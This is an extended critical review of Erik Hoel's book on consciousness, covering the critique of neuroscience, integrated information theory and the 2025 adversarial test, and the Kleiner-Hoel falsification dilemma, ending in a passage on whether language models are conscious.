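# Erik Hoel's "The World Behind the World" on consciousness and machines

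## The two perspectives and the case against today's neuroscience

*The World Behind the World* (2023), by the American neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel, is about why consciousness is so hard for science to explain. Consciousness here means subjective experience, or what it is like to be a given person or animal. Hoel traces the difficulty to two ways of describing the world that diverged over thousands of years. He thinks neuroscience is in poor shape because it has to combine them and has hardly tried.

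Hoel earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison under Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory (IIT), a leading theory of consciousness. His novel *The Revelations* (2021) is a murder mystery among consciousness researchers. He also writes a newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, where he describes himself as an essayist first and a scientist second. When he announced *The World Behind the World* to subscribers, he said that it gathered the problems he had worked on since graduate school and that he was in effect giving away his scientific career.

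The library record for Hoel (2023), *The world behind the world*, lists the titles of the book's eleven chapters. Three introduce the two perspectives and their history. In a fourth, "Neuroscience in need of a revolution", Hoel attacks his own field. Five more cover theories of consciousness and end with the conjecture that science may be unable to produce such a theory. The last two are about causation and free will.

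### Two ways of describing the world

In his summary of *The World Behind the World* for the Next Big Idea Club, Hoel defines two perspectives. The extrinsic perspective describes the world in terms of mechanism, meaning what can be measured and what causes what. An engineering diagram is extrinsic, as is the statement that neuron A fired and then neuron B fired. The intrinsic perspective describes the world in terms of experience, including thoughts, feelings and sensations. Hoel adds that people switch between the two all day without noticing and sometimes use the wrong one, as when a driver pleads with a broken-down car to tell him what is the matter.

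This closely resembles the old contrast between subjective and objective, and EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on Consciousness, Free Will, and the Limits of Science*, a podcast interview, introduces the book in those terms. But "subjective" and "objective" usually sort facts or judgements by whether they depend on someone's point of view, while Hoel's terms sort descriptions. He calls the intrinsic perspective a "frame we take on", a phrase from the book quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *The World Behind the World*, and a frame can be crude or refined. A novelist's account of a character's grief is intrinsic, yet it is as public as a wiring diagram and can be better or worse done. Hoel is also less sure of the older contrast than his scheme might suggest. Answering a reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, he wrote that he was not fully confident of a clean line between subjectivity and objectivity,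 and that if the problem has an answer, it probably lies there.

Most things need only one description, and a bridge, for example, can be described without the intrinsic perspective. The brain is the exception, since a single event in it seems to need both an intrinsic and an extrinsic description, and no known law connects the firing of particular neurons with the taste of ice cream. In his summary Hoel calls this missing connection a big hole in the middle of the world.

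### How the perspectives developed

Because the perspectives are ways of describing, they can have a history even if experience itself has no significant one. Hoel argues that people had to develop both, using literature to describe the inner world and science to describe the outer. His favourite illustration is one story told three times. In the ancient Egyptian "Story of the Shipwrecked Sailor", a man washes up on an island and meets a snake thirty cubits long. He uncovers his face, lies on his belly, and hears the snake ask who brought him, but the story doesn't mention his feelings. In the *Odyssey*, the monster is a Cyclops in a cave, and Odysseus reports that his men's spirit broke "for terror of his deep voice and monstrous self". James Joyce's *Ulysses* moves the scene to a Dublin pub, with a huge man in an eyepatch as the Cyclops and a mangy dog standing guard, and the narrator describes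 his feelings about the dog at some length.

The comparison is a good illustration but rather weak evidence, because three texts in three genres, two of them in translation, cannot establish a trend across more than three thousand years. The Egyptian tale is also less flat than the excerpt suggests. Later in the tale, the snake tells the sailor that a falling star killed its whole family, and that it could have died of grief when it found them. The comparison does show a change in how much room a narrator gives to inner life. *Mystery to Ourselves*, in Miller's Book Review, finds the same change between Homer and the lyric poet Sappho, and notes that Hoel himself admits it can be overstated. The development ends in the novel, which Hoel's book calls "the purest expression of the intrinsic perspective".

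The psychologist Julian Jaynes drew a far more radical conclusion from the absence of inner experience in early texts. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he argued that ancient people mistook their own impulses for the voices of gods, and that consciousness arose only in the Bronze Age Near East. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* dates this change to between about 1500 and 750 BC. Hoel counts Jaynes's book among his inspirations but rejects its thesis. He thinks the ancients had experiences like ours but lacked the words for them. He relies on a 1977 review by the philosopher Ned Block, who objected that Jaynes had confused how people think with their theories of how they think.

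*Fact Checking Erik Hoel's "The World behind the World"* (McVeigh, 2023) sharply criticizes Hoel's treatment of Jaynes. Brian McVeigh, an anthropologist, is partisan, since he writes for the Julian Jaynes Society, but he cites page numbers. Hoel attributes to Jaynes the view that consciousness came from increased communication between the brain's hemispheres, then dismisses this as biologically impossible in so short a time. According to McVeigh, Jaynes held that language and culture constructed consciousness, without any necessary change in the brain. If so, Hoel's biological rebuttal doesn't apply to Jaynes's view. (The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes the opposite complaint in Nautilus' *Consciousness Began When the Gods Stopped Speaking*, that by giving consciousness a cultural origin, Jaynes "disavows consciousness as a biological phenomenon".) Block's objection still applies, because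 it works equally well against a cultural thesis. McVeigh answers that in some cases a concept and the thing itself are identical. That may hold for consciousness as Jaynes defines it, a kind of introspective self-narration. It is much harder to believe of experience in Hoel's sense, since someone can feel a toothache without having words for it.

The extrinsic perspective also had to be invented, and Hoel singles out Galileo. In *The Assayer*, his 1623 manifesto, Galileo argued that science should be written in mathematics and keep to what one can measure and count. Hoel thinks it was luck that the decisive step came in Europe and not in Rome or Song China, and he gives part of the credit to the "Republic of Letters", the network of correspondence among early modern scholars. Most important for the rest of the book, science advanced by leaving colour, purpose and feeling out of its account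 and assigning them to the mind. In a passage that Dylan Schleicher's review of *The World Behind the World* (2023) quotes, Hoel says that we have pushed all of this back into "the three pound object that sits inside our skulls", so neuroscience is left to explain everything that the other sciences set aside.

A review excerpted on Book Marks' page for *The World Behind the World*, apparently by the philosopher Julian Baggini, grants that the key point is well made but complains that "the argument is speculative and the timeline too neat". That is a fair criticism of the three-stories version, but less so of what Hoel says elsewhere. On Khan's podcast, in the episode *Erik Hoel*, he described the inner world fading from texts again after the fall of Rome, when literacy shrank and writing went back to tax records and farming manuals, so he does not think the development ran in one direction.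 Hoel also admits at the start of the book that it covers only "the West". His argument about neuroscience depends only on the claim that modern science grew up by excluding experience, which a critic of the timeline can accept.

### The argument that neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic

Psychology began with William James in 1890 as the study of a stream of consciousness. Hoel says the behaviourists, above all B. F. Skinner, then stopped studying the stream but kept its parts: attention, memory, perception and action. Neuroscience took over those parts. Hoel concludes that the field's status "is, secretly, a scandal", and that it has never had its "Big Theory moment". He calls it "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described sciences as moving from one shared framework, or paradigm, to another. A pre-paradigmatic science has data and methods but no shared theory to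 organise them.

In the book this takes up a single chapter. Hoel had earlier tried it as an academic article, which got some way through a journal's process before being dropped. The explicit version, with numbered premises, comes from a later text, the January 2024 essay *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why*, which contains small excerpts from the book. A neurotechnology company that studies consciousness sponsored the essay, and Hoel discloses this. The argument runs:

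Premise 1: Consciousness is the primary function of the brain.

Premise 2: There is no well-accepted theory of consciousness.

Conclusion: Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic.

Most of the essay presents evidence that neuroscience is doing badly, which is not part of either premise. Hoel reasons that the premises explain these failures, so the failures support them. The support from each piece of evidence therefore depends on whether the neglect of consciousness would explain it.

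### The evidence of failure

One problem is sample size. In 2022 Scott Marek, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues published *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* in *Nature*. A brain-wide association study looks for correlations, across people, between some feature of the brain and some trait, such as intelligence or symptoms of depression. The team repeatedly drew small samples from scans of about 50,000 people and found that the correlations varied from sample to sample. The true correlations were tiny, so a typical study of about 25 people was very likely to miss them and likely to find false ones. Hoel cites the need for thousands of participants and writes, "This is not a bar most neuroimaging studies pass."

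That last step goes too far, because Marek and colleagues exempted work with larger effects, including lesion studies, interventions and comparisons within one person. An experiment that shows the same volunteer faces and then houses is not an association study and does not need thousands of volunteers. Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager replied in *Nature* in 2023 that even for associations, a few hundred people or fewer can be enough for some traits if the analysis combines many brain features and tests its predictions on new data. The finding identifies a serious problem in a large and popular branch of neuroimaging, but it does not cover most of neuroscience, and larger samples would fix the problem without any reference to consciousness.

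Hoel's second, deeper criticism concerns averaging. Neuroscientists usually present a stimulus many times and average the responses, because any single trial looks like noise. Hoel asks whether the brain has any use for that average, since a person sees each picture clearly the first time. A 2021 preprint proposed a test with two conditions. If averages matter, single responses should resemble the average closely enough for other brain regions to recognise it, and an animal should do better on trials where the resemblance is greater. In the Intrinsic Perspective essay, Hoel reports that recordings from mice met neither condition, and complains that the paper had one citation and had still not passed peer review.

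It passed a few months later, and Alejandro Tlaie and colleagues published it in *PLOS Computational Biology* in 2024 as *What Does the Mean Mean?*. The published results are more mixed than Hoel's account. Both conditions failed in recordings from 71 brain areas of mice judging visual contrast, but largely held in recordings from the touch areas of mice that had learned to detect artificial stimulation there. The averages seem to be meaningful when an experiment tightly constrains the animal's behaviour, and much less so when it does not. This is still uncomfortable for the field, because animals' behaviour outside laboratories is seldom so constrained.

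Hoel's most memorable example is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied the MOS 6502, an early home-computer processor, as if they did not know how it worked. The chip has 3,510 transistors and could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which is far more than anyone has for a brain. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience: mapping connections, correlating pairs of transistors, averaging activity over regions as a brain scanner does, and disabling transistors one at a time to imitate brain damage. About half of these "lesions" had no effect, and nearly all the rest stopped the chip altogether, but 98 stopped only *Donkey Kong*. Those 98 transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to the game,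 which merely happened to depend on them. A naive reader of the data would conclude that they were dedicated to *Donkey Kong*.

Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is an excellent warning about method, especially against the habit Hoel mocks most, explaining a mental ability by saying where in the brain it happens. But it counts against his diagnosis. The study failed for lack of the concept of a processor, with its registers, clock and instructions, rather than for lack of a theory of consciousness. If the standard methods fail on an object where consciousness is irrelevant, then neglecting consciousness cannot be the general reason they fail. The essay's argument that brains should be at least as opaque as artificial neural networks, whose own builders cannot say how they work, has the same problem. Hoel may be right about the opacity, but he traces it to mathematics, and a theory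 of consciousness would not obviously remove it.

Some work published since the essay could fairly be called fundamental. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. The same month, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simple computer model built from the diagram. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and predicted which other neurons the fly needs to start feeding, and experiments on living flies largely confirmed the predictions. This explains a behaviour without referring to experience, although the chip study suggests that such a map should teach us little. Other recent results support Hoel's case better. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a group of a dozen laboratories running one identical experiment, reported recordings from more than 600,000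 neurons in 139 mice making a simple decision. Signals related to the choice and the reward appeared across most of the brain, which counts against explaining brain functions by location. Neither project has produced a general theory of what brains do, so the complaint about a missing "Big Theory" stands, at least for whole brains of any size.

### Whether consciousness is what the brain is for

The argument then depends on premise 1. Hoel argues for it from ordinary life. You drink because you are thirsty and turn the wheel because you have somewhere to go. Memory and attention operate within a stream of experience, he says, and unconscious processes serve it "like marvelous butlers". But introspection is poor evidence for this premise. It can only detect what is conscious, so it would give the same result however much of the brain's work was unconscious.

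Hoel disputes that experiments have settled the matter against him. The best-known experiments concern blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess, they can locate or identify things there well above chance. Hoel points out that the literature rests heavily on three patients, known as GY, DB and TN. Patients have reported "dark shadows" or "white halos" in the blind area, and careful tests on GY found degraded visual experience. In other cases, the effect vanished once patients could give graded answers instead of yes or no. These findings make blindsight a doubtful example of seeing with no experience at all, but they don't refute the milder claim that some visual work gets done without a matching experience. In a 2021 reply to a similar critique by the philosopher Ian Phillips, Matthias Michel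 and Hakwan Lau conceded that some patients keep some awareness, but maintained that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than the patient's performance would lead one to expect. A gap of that sort is enough to establish the milder claim.

The gorilla experiment is weaker evidence for either side. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count passes in a basketball video, and many failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Hoel says that only 8% noticed in the hardest condition, against 60% in a recent replication attempt, and he expects the effect to be gone within a decade. But about half the viewers noticed across all conditions of the original experiment, so 60% is not much higher, and it means 40% still missed the gorilla. It is also unclear how the result bears on premise 1, since the narrowness of attention tells us little about what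 the brain is for. One reader who had missed the gorilla commented on the essay that he was simply concentrating on the ball, and that he saw no argument there against the primacy of consciousness.

The better objections came from other readers in The Intrinsic Perspective's comment thread. One argued that the cerebellum, basal ganglia and motor cortex control where each foot lands when we walk, and that we cannot consciously take over the job even when we try. The same reader added that breathing and digestion continue during sleep, and that the brain still monitors the surroundings enough to wake the sleeper. Hoel replied that tasks may become automatic and drop out of consciousness, but that we know of few that happen without reference to an ongoing stream of it. This is plausible for walking to the shops but not for breathing. A self-described neuroscientist who agreed with "80%" of the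 essay disagreed with Hoel on this premise, and leaned towards the view that the brain's job is to keep improving its predictions of the world.

Another reader brought up the tunicate, a sea creature that swims as a larva and digests its own brain once it has settled on a rock. Some neuroscientists take this as a sign that brains are for movement. Hoel replies that the earliest brains probably did their processing unconsciously, and that evolution later hit on conscious processing, which was "far superior". This concedes a lot, because it makes consciousness one way of doing a job that brains already had. That job, whether we call it guiding movement or something broader, has the better claim to be the brain's primary function. Hoel's evidence that conscious processing is superior is that people learn from much less data than AI systems do. This supports him only if we already know that the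 AI systems are unconscious and that this explains why they need more data.

Few would now dispute the more modest premise that consciousness is *a* major function of the human brain, and one that neuroscience has neglected, and these objections do not refute it.

### What follows from a missing theory

Hoel says that nobody can quibble with premise 2, and he is right, because several theories of consciousness compete and none is generally accepted. But the conclusion follows only if we add a third premise, that a science with no accepted theory of its object's primary function is pre-paradigmatic. The history of biology makes that doubtful. Hoel often compares neuroscience with biology before the theory of evolution, and he models his slogan, that nothing in the brain makes sense "except in the light of consciousness", on the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line about evolution. Yet before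 Darwin published, biologists already had cell theory and knew that blood circulates, and these ideas organised a great deal of successful research. Neuroscience has similar achievements. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations of 1952, which describe how a nerve impulse arises, are an excellent example of what Kuhn meant by a shared model. Hoel himself accepts that there has been progress on individual neurons.

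Hoel's use of Kuhn is also open to question. He describes a pre-paradigmatic field as one marked by insecurity over an anomaly, and supports this with a passage in which Kuhn discusses Galileo, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. Those are mostly examples of crisis, the stage at which an established paradigm breaks down. A field that has never had a paradigm is in a different condition, because an anomaly can arise only where there was already an expectation. One reader raised this in the comments and suggested as a test that a clever amateur can still contribute to a field before it has a paradigm, as Benjamin Franklin did to the study of electricity. Hoel did not think an amateur could contribute to neuroscience today, because most of its subfields have become too technical. He was much more willing to believe that an amateur could contribute to the understanding of consciousness, where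 "even experts are usually just as stumped as when they started out". By that test, the science of consciousness is pre-paradigmatic but neuroscience as a whole is not.

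## Theories of consciousness and whether science can have one

Scientists who lack a shared theory can gather data until one emerges, or they can start with a bold theory and then test it. Consciousness researchers have tried both. In the summary of his book, Hoel describes the two approaches as two houses, each founded by a Nobel laureate.

### Crick's house and Edelman's

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, began the search for the "neural correlates of consciousness", the brain events that accompany particular experiences. In 1990 he and Christof Koch proposed that the correlate was neurons firing at a certain frequency, and in 2005 they proposed the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex. Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, wanted a major theoretical advance before the experiments. Hoel trained in Edelman's tradition under Giulio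 Tononi, who had collaborated with Edelman.

In Lux Capital's *The Consciousness Winter with Erik Hoel*, a podcast interview, Hoel praises Crick's approach as a smart way to do experiments while staying neutral about how neurons could produce experience. But he thinks people who expect the answer to emerge from the data alone are "dead wrong". He gives the example of a dish of neurons firing at Crick's frequency. Correlations collected from human brains can't settle whether the dish feels anything, which a theory should be able to do.

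Hoel wants a theory of consciousness to map the state of a brain to a description of what that brain is experiencing. By this standard, he says, integrated information theory is the only theory of consciousness. Its main rival is Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many processes to use. Hoel complains that nobody can tell him what counts as a workspace. He asks whether a guard in the video game *Skyrim* would become conscious if a programmer gave him a small shared board where his commands were posted for sub-routines to read. This is a good complaint against the bulletin-board version of the theory, but it has less force against the neural version developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others. That version specifies brain regions and timings, so it can be falsified, though only in brains.

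### From experience to phi

Tononi's theory starts from experience and works back to the brain. He lists properties that every experience seems to have and treats them as axioms. The 2014 version has five: an experience exists for the one who has it, has structure, is specific, is unified, and has definite borders. For each, he asks what a physical system would have to be like to support it. For example, nobody sees the left half of a page separately from the right half, so Tononi reasons that the causal workings of a conscious system cannot be divided into independent parts.

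Phi measures how far a system meets that condition. It is based on how tightly the system's current state constrains what the system was doing a moment ago and what it will do next. Cutting the system in two, by severing the connections that run from one part to the other, can reduce this constraint. Phi is the loss at whichever possible cut does the least damage. Where candidate systems overlap, the one with the highest phi is the conscious one.

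If two units, A and B, each copy the other's last state, cutting the connection in either direction loses information, so phi is above zero. If B copies A but A ignores B, no information flows from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and phi is zero. Phi is also zero for any network in which signals only travel forward. Calculating phi for a brain is infeasible because the number of possible cuts roughly doubles with each added element.

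Hoel worked on integrated information theory (IIT) as a graduate student and still rates it above its rivals for its ambition and mathematics, but he told Lux Capital that he had publicly called it "almost certainly wrong". One of his reasons is that IIT has trouble with falsification. Another is that engineers have found it easy to build minds without paying attention to integrated information. The second reason is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same interview that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately. If they can, the engineers may have built intelligence without consciousness, which would not count against IIT.

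*Falsification and consciousness* (2020), which Hoel wrote with the mathematical philosopher Johannes Kleiner, gives a better reason why IIT's starting point in experience cannot excuse it from experimental tests. The theory's axioms do not determine its mathematics, so someone could agree that experience is unified and still measure unity in some other way.

Kleiner and Hoel were less persuaded by the best-known objection to IIT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that some simple grids of components have very high phi. In their view, the oddity of this prediction proves nothing by itself, because nobody has independent evidence about what it is like to be a grid. Hoel (2026) is a little more permissive in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. He now allows that a theory's prediction that very simple systems are more conscious than humans could count against it,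 provided the critic states the assumption that simple behaviour is evidence against rich experience.

### The test of 2025

Advocates of IIT and global workspace theory have since helped design an experiment to test the two theories against each other. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Tononi, Koch and Dehaene were among the authors, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. Both sides agreed beforehand on what would count as a pass or a failure.

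The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or a second and a half, and watched for occasional targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Main result |
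|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | At the back of the cortex; the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects; only the back clearly distinguished which way a face was turned |
| How does an experience last? | Activity at the back continues as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex "ignites" briefly when the picture appears and again when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the double ignition |
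| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither |

The missing second ignition is the hardest of these failures to explain away, because the same analysis found the double pattern at ten electrodes in the visual cortex, so the method could detect it. IIT's failure on synchrony is less certain, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas that mattered, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A second, exploratory measure did detect brief prefrontal connections of the kind workspace theorists expected, while connections at the back of the brain were again too brief for IIT. Although IIT passed the agreed test on duration, information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, when participants were presumably still seeing it turned that way.

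Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They also point out that they tested where each theory's supporters place consciousness in the brain, but not the mathematical core of either theory. They did not measure phi, and a supporter of IIT could place consciousness in a different brain region and keep the theory.

Hoel's 2026 paper cites the episode as a sign that even well-funded collaborations of this kind fail, and notes that accusations of pseudoscience followed. That view is too gloomy, because two theories made risky predictions and got some of them wrong, which is how science is supposed to work. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes the problem to the measurements instead, since other theories share several of the predictions and a result about one region bears on all of them. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) extend the contest to monkeys and mice in *Protocol for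 testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### A zombie and a princess

To test anything, the researchers had to know what their participants were experiencing. They assumed that someone shown a clear picture of a face saw a face, and a surprise memory test in a separate experiment supported this. The assumption is uncontroversial for people. In principle, though, a being might behave exactly like a conscious person while experiencing nothing. Philosophers call such a being a zombie.

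A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to an ordinary person and behaves the same way, but has no experience. Whether such a creature is possible matters because, as Nautilus' *Zombies Must Be Dualists* explains, if two identical collections of atoms could differ in consciousness, then consciousness would have to be something more than the atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the Victorian view, associated with T. H. Huxley, that people are "conscious automata" whose experiences are by-products with no effect on what their bodies do. If that were so, the bodies could presumably carry on without the experiences.

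A chapter of Hoel's book is titled "The Tale of Zombie Descartes", after the philosopher who found that he could not doubt his own thinking. A zombie Descartes, physically identical to the original but without consciousness, would write "I think, therefore I am" just as confidently. In Preposterous Universe's *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll uses this case against the view that consciousness is something extra that leaves the behaviour of matter unchanged. On that view, we would say the same things about our experiences whether or not we had them, so it is hard to see why we should trust what we say.

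The alternative is that experience does affect matter, but then someone has to explain how. Another of Hoel's chapters is titled "The Princess and the Philosopher", and the princess is presumably Elisabeth of Bohemia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia*, she pressed Descartes in their letters on how mind and body could act on each other if they were really distinct substances.

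### The Kleiner-Hoel dilemma

No measurement could distinguish a zombie from a conscious person, because the two match internally as well as in behavior. Kleiner and Hoel instead consider systems that behave alike but work differently inside, which engineers routinely build.

Testing a theory of consciousness takes two kinds of data. The experimenter applies the theory to data about a system's workings, such as a brain scan, to predict what the system is experiencing. The experimenter also uses data about the system's behaviour, such as a spoken report or a button press, to infer what it is experiencing. If the inferred experience is not among those predicted, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

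What Kleiner and Hoel call a substitution replaces a system with one that behaves the same but works differently. The inference stays the same because the behaviour does, but the prediction may change completely. If *o* is the data from the original system and *o′* the data from its replacement, then inf(*o*) = inf(*o′*). If the prediction does change completely, pred(*o*) and pred(*o′*) have no experience in common. The one inferred experience then cannot belong to both sets of predictions, so there is a mismatch in at least one of the two systems.

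Adrien Doerig and colleagues had made an argument of this kind against IIT in 2019. In a simple example, units A and B feed each other. At each tick, B copies A's last state, while A takes B's last state and reverses it if a light is shining. A also switches a lamp. Phi is above zero because each unit depends on the other. An engineer can get the same behaviour for three ticks without a loop by building three copies of the pair, with the first feeding the second and the second feeding the third. If the lamp follows each A in turn, it responds to every pattern of light exactly as before, but phi is now zero because there are no backward connections to cut. Longer runs need more copies. This is called "unfolding" a recurrent network into a feedforward one. If the lamp were a spoken report of seeing red, IIT would attribute an experience to the first network and none to the second, even though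 both gave the same report.

Kleiner and Hoel's theorem generalises this. They assume that a theory makes more than one prediction, and that data about a system's internal workings can vary while data about its behaviour stay fixed, a condition they call independence. Then a substitution exists for every possible report. They conclude that either every inference from behaviour is wrong or the theory is already false. They add that Turing machines or cellular automata could replace brains, just as unfolded networks could, so the problem is not limited to IIT.

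A theorist might escape this problem by tying the theory's predictions to behaviour. Suppose the theory is that people see red whenever they report seeing red. Then nothing, including a substitution, can produce a mismatch, because the prediction repeats the inference and the experiment adds nothing. Kleiner and Hoel prove that a theory whose predictions depend strictly on reports is either already false or impossible to refute. In 2026, Hoel calls theories of the second kind "trivial". He applies the term to behaviourism and to Daniel Dennett's version of the workspace theory, in which being globally accessible simply *is* being conscious. The neural version is not trivial, as the missing ignition showed. The Kleiner-Hoel dilemma is that a theory risks refutation by substitution if its predictions are independent of behaviour, and triviality if they are tied to it.

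### Replies to the dilemma

In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) replied that substitutions do not exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which identify mental states by what they do. In his 2026 paper, Hoel answers this kind of criticism by arguing that a theory whose predictions always change in step with the inferences is about inputs and outputs alone, and is therefore trivial. That seems right within its scope. A functionalist theory that also depends on the steps between input and output avoids triviality, but then another program with the same outputs can serve as a substitution. Hoel adds a related proof. For any computable task, there is a shortest program that performs it. If a theory treats this program differently from the one actually running, its predictions and the inferences will not match. Otherwise, the theory depends only on the task.

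All of this relies on trusting the substitute's report, and that part of the argument is weaker than it looks. The 2020 proof shows that for every possible report, there is *some* system for which theory and report disagree. It does not show that if the theory is right, every inference is wrong. A supporter of IIT can say that the report is correct when it comes from the brain and mistaken when it comes from the unfolded copy. Supporters have been saying something like this for years. In his 2019 book, Koch accepts that a computer could behave just as a person does and have a very different experience, or none.

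Kleiner and Hoel reject a rule that only human reports count. They object that it would discard evidence from animal behaviour, so that an octopus acting as if in pain could never count against a theory that denied it pain. They also suspect that substitutions are possible within human brains, for instance with magnetic stimulation. But a supporter of IIT could keep the evidence from animals and trust reports less as the reporter's workings become less like ours. The 2025 experiment also produced results that were difficult for both theories using only human subjects.

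They also consider the objection that their argument would equally refute the theory of heat. They answer that we can access temperature in two independent ways, because one instrument measures the motion of the molecules and a thermometer measures the temperature. In consciousness research, they say, both sets of data come from the physical system and none come from the experience itself. This assumes what many physicalists deny. If an experience is a physical process in the brain, as temperature is a matter of molecular motion, then a report can be an effect of the experience just as a thermometer's reading is an effect of the heat. A thermometer rigged to read twenty degrees in all weathers is a substitution of sorts, and it doesn't refute the theory of heat. We can expose the rigged thermometer by using another one, however, whereas for consciousness we have only reports and behaviour.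 The dilemma describes this serious handicap well. When we extend a theory from people to very different systems, no report from those systems can check it without begging the question, but this doesn't mean that the theory is false.

Kleiner and Hoel leave open two ways a theory of consciousness might be testable. First, its predictions about experience and the experimenter's inferences about experience might partly depend on each other, which they call lenient dependency. In 2020 they knew of no theory that achieved this, but Hoel later proposed continual learning as a candidate. Second, experience might change what matter does in ways physics alone would not predict. Scientists could test such a theory by looking for those physical changes, but it would have to answer Elisabeth of Bohemia's question to Descartes about how an immaterial mind can move a body.

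### Scientific incompleteness

In the book Hoel raises a more radical possibility, that no theory of consciousness is to be had. He calls it scientific incompleteness. In his summary it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Formal systems in mathematics are incomplete, as Kurt Gödel proved.

Premise 2: The source of the trouble is self-reference.

Premise 3: Science becomes self-referential when it turns to the consciousness of the scientists themselves.

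Conclusion: Science may be incomplete too, and consciousness may be what it cannot explain.

Hoel says he cannot prove this. He also grants that science "isn't normally thought of as a formal system", and asks us to imagine that it is.

Premise 1 needs a qualification. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, provided that a machine could list its axioms and that it contains enough arithmetic. Some weaker systems, including some versions of geometry, are complete. Premise 2 is even looser. Hoel illustrates it with the liar who says "I am lying right now", a sentence that is false if true and true if false. Gödel's sentence is similar, but in effect it states "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true but unprovable, which is not a paradox. Self-reference is also usually harmless.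 For example, "This sentence has five words" is true, and programmers write programs that print their own code.

That matters for premise 3, since scientists often study themselves without trouble. Cardiologists have hearts, and linguists use language to write about language. Hoel would reply that consciousness is different, because all observation depends on it and science began by leaving it out. Perhaps so, but then the argument depends on the exclusion of experience rather than on the recursion.

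To turn the analogy into a proof, somebody would first have to specify science as a formal system, with a language, axioms and rules of inference. The objection that science is not a formal system is strongest here, because scientists add new premises when observations require them and drop old ones, while a formal system's axioms are fixed. Next, the system would have to be able to express claims about its own explanations, as Gödel made arithmetic express claims about proofs by coding proofs as numbers. The hardest step would be to construct a statement about consciousness that can be explained only if it cannot be explained. Nobody has done this, and it is far from clear that "red looks like this" has the right form. Finally, the proof would have to rule out a remedy available in mathematics, where a stronger system can settle a sentence that a weaker one could not, though it will have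 an undecidable sentence of its own. Science might similarly explain consciousness by adding a new principle that links brains to experiences, and be incomplete about something else.

Hoel points to proofs that some questions in physics are undecidable, though he admits that they concern edge cases. The best known is about the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest state. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no general method can determine whether an idealised, infinitely large material has one. This does not put any real material beyond explanation. Hoel also says that incompleteness would "perfectly explain" why consciousness is so hard. The youth of the field would explain it just as well, since by his own account it had almost no standing before the 1980s.

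The conjecture is best read as a worry, which is mostly how Hoel treats it. In the book he writes only that it is "possible" that the zone where quality meets quantity will never be resolved to our satisfaction. He told Lux Capital that the link between neural activity and experience must be fairly lawful, and that some modern equivalent of Einstein the patent clerk would probably find an elegant way to state it.

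The Kleiner-Hoel dilemma gives a more concrete reason for the same pessimism. If it applied to every theory and every system, including humans, a true theory of consciousness might exist but be impossible to test. This argument is about evidence and doesn't depend on Gödel. In a 2026 paper, Hoel says that a truly universal dilemma would support the book's conjecture, but he argues that people probably escape the dilemma because they never stop learning.

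## Whether machines could be conscious

If people escape the Kleiner-Hoel dilemma because they never stop learning, a machine that has stopped learning may not. In December 2025, Hoel used this idea to argue that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, are not conscious. *The World Behind the World*, published more than two years earlier, says little about machines.

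### The book and the interviews of 2023

None of the book's chapters is about machines. Hoel's summary for the Next Big Idea Club doesn't discuss machine consciousness, and neither does the list of contents he gave his subscribers. However, the publisher, Simon & Schuster, lists "why it may be impossible for AI to ever become conscious" among the book's topics, and one early reader reported on Goodreads that the book argues against conscious machines. The passage on AI which that reader quotes is about the opacity of networks such as GPT-3, an early LLM, and leaves open whether any of them feels anything.

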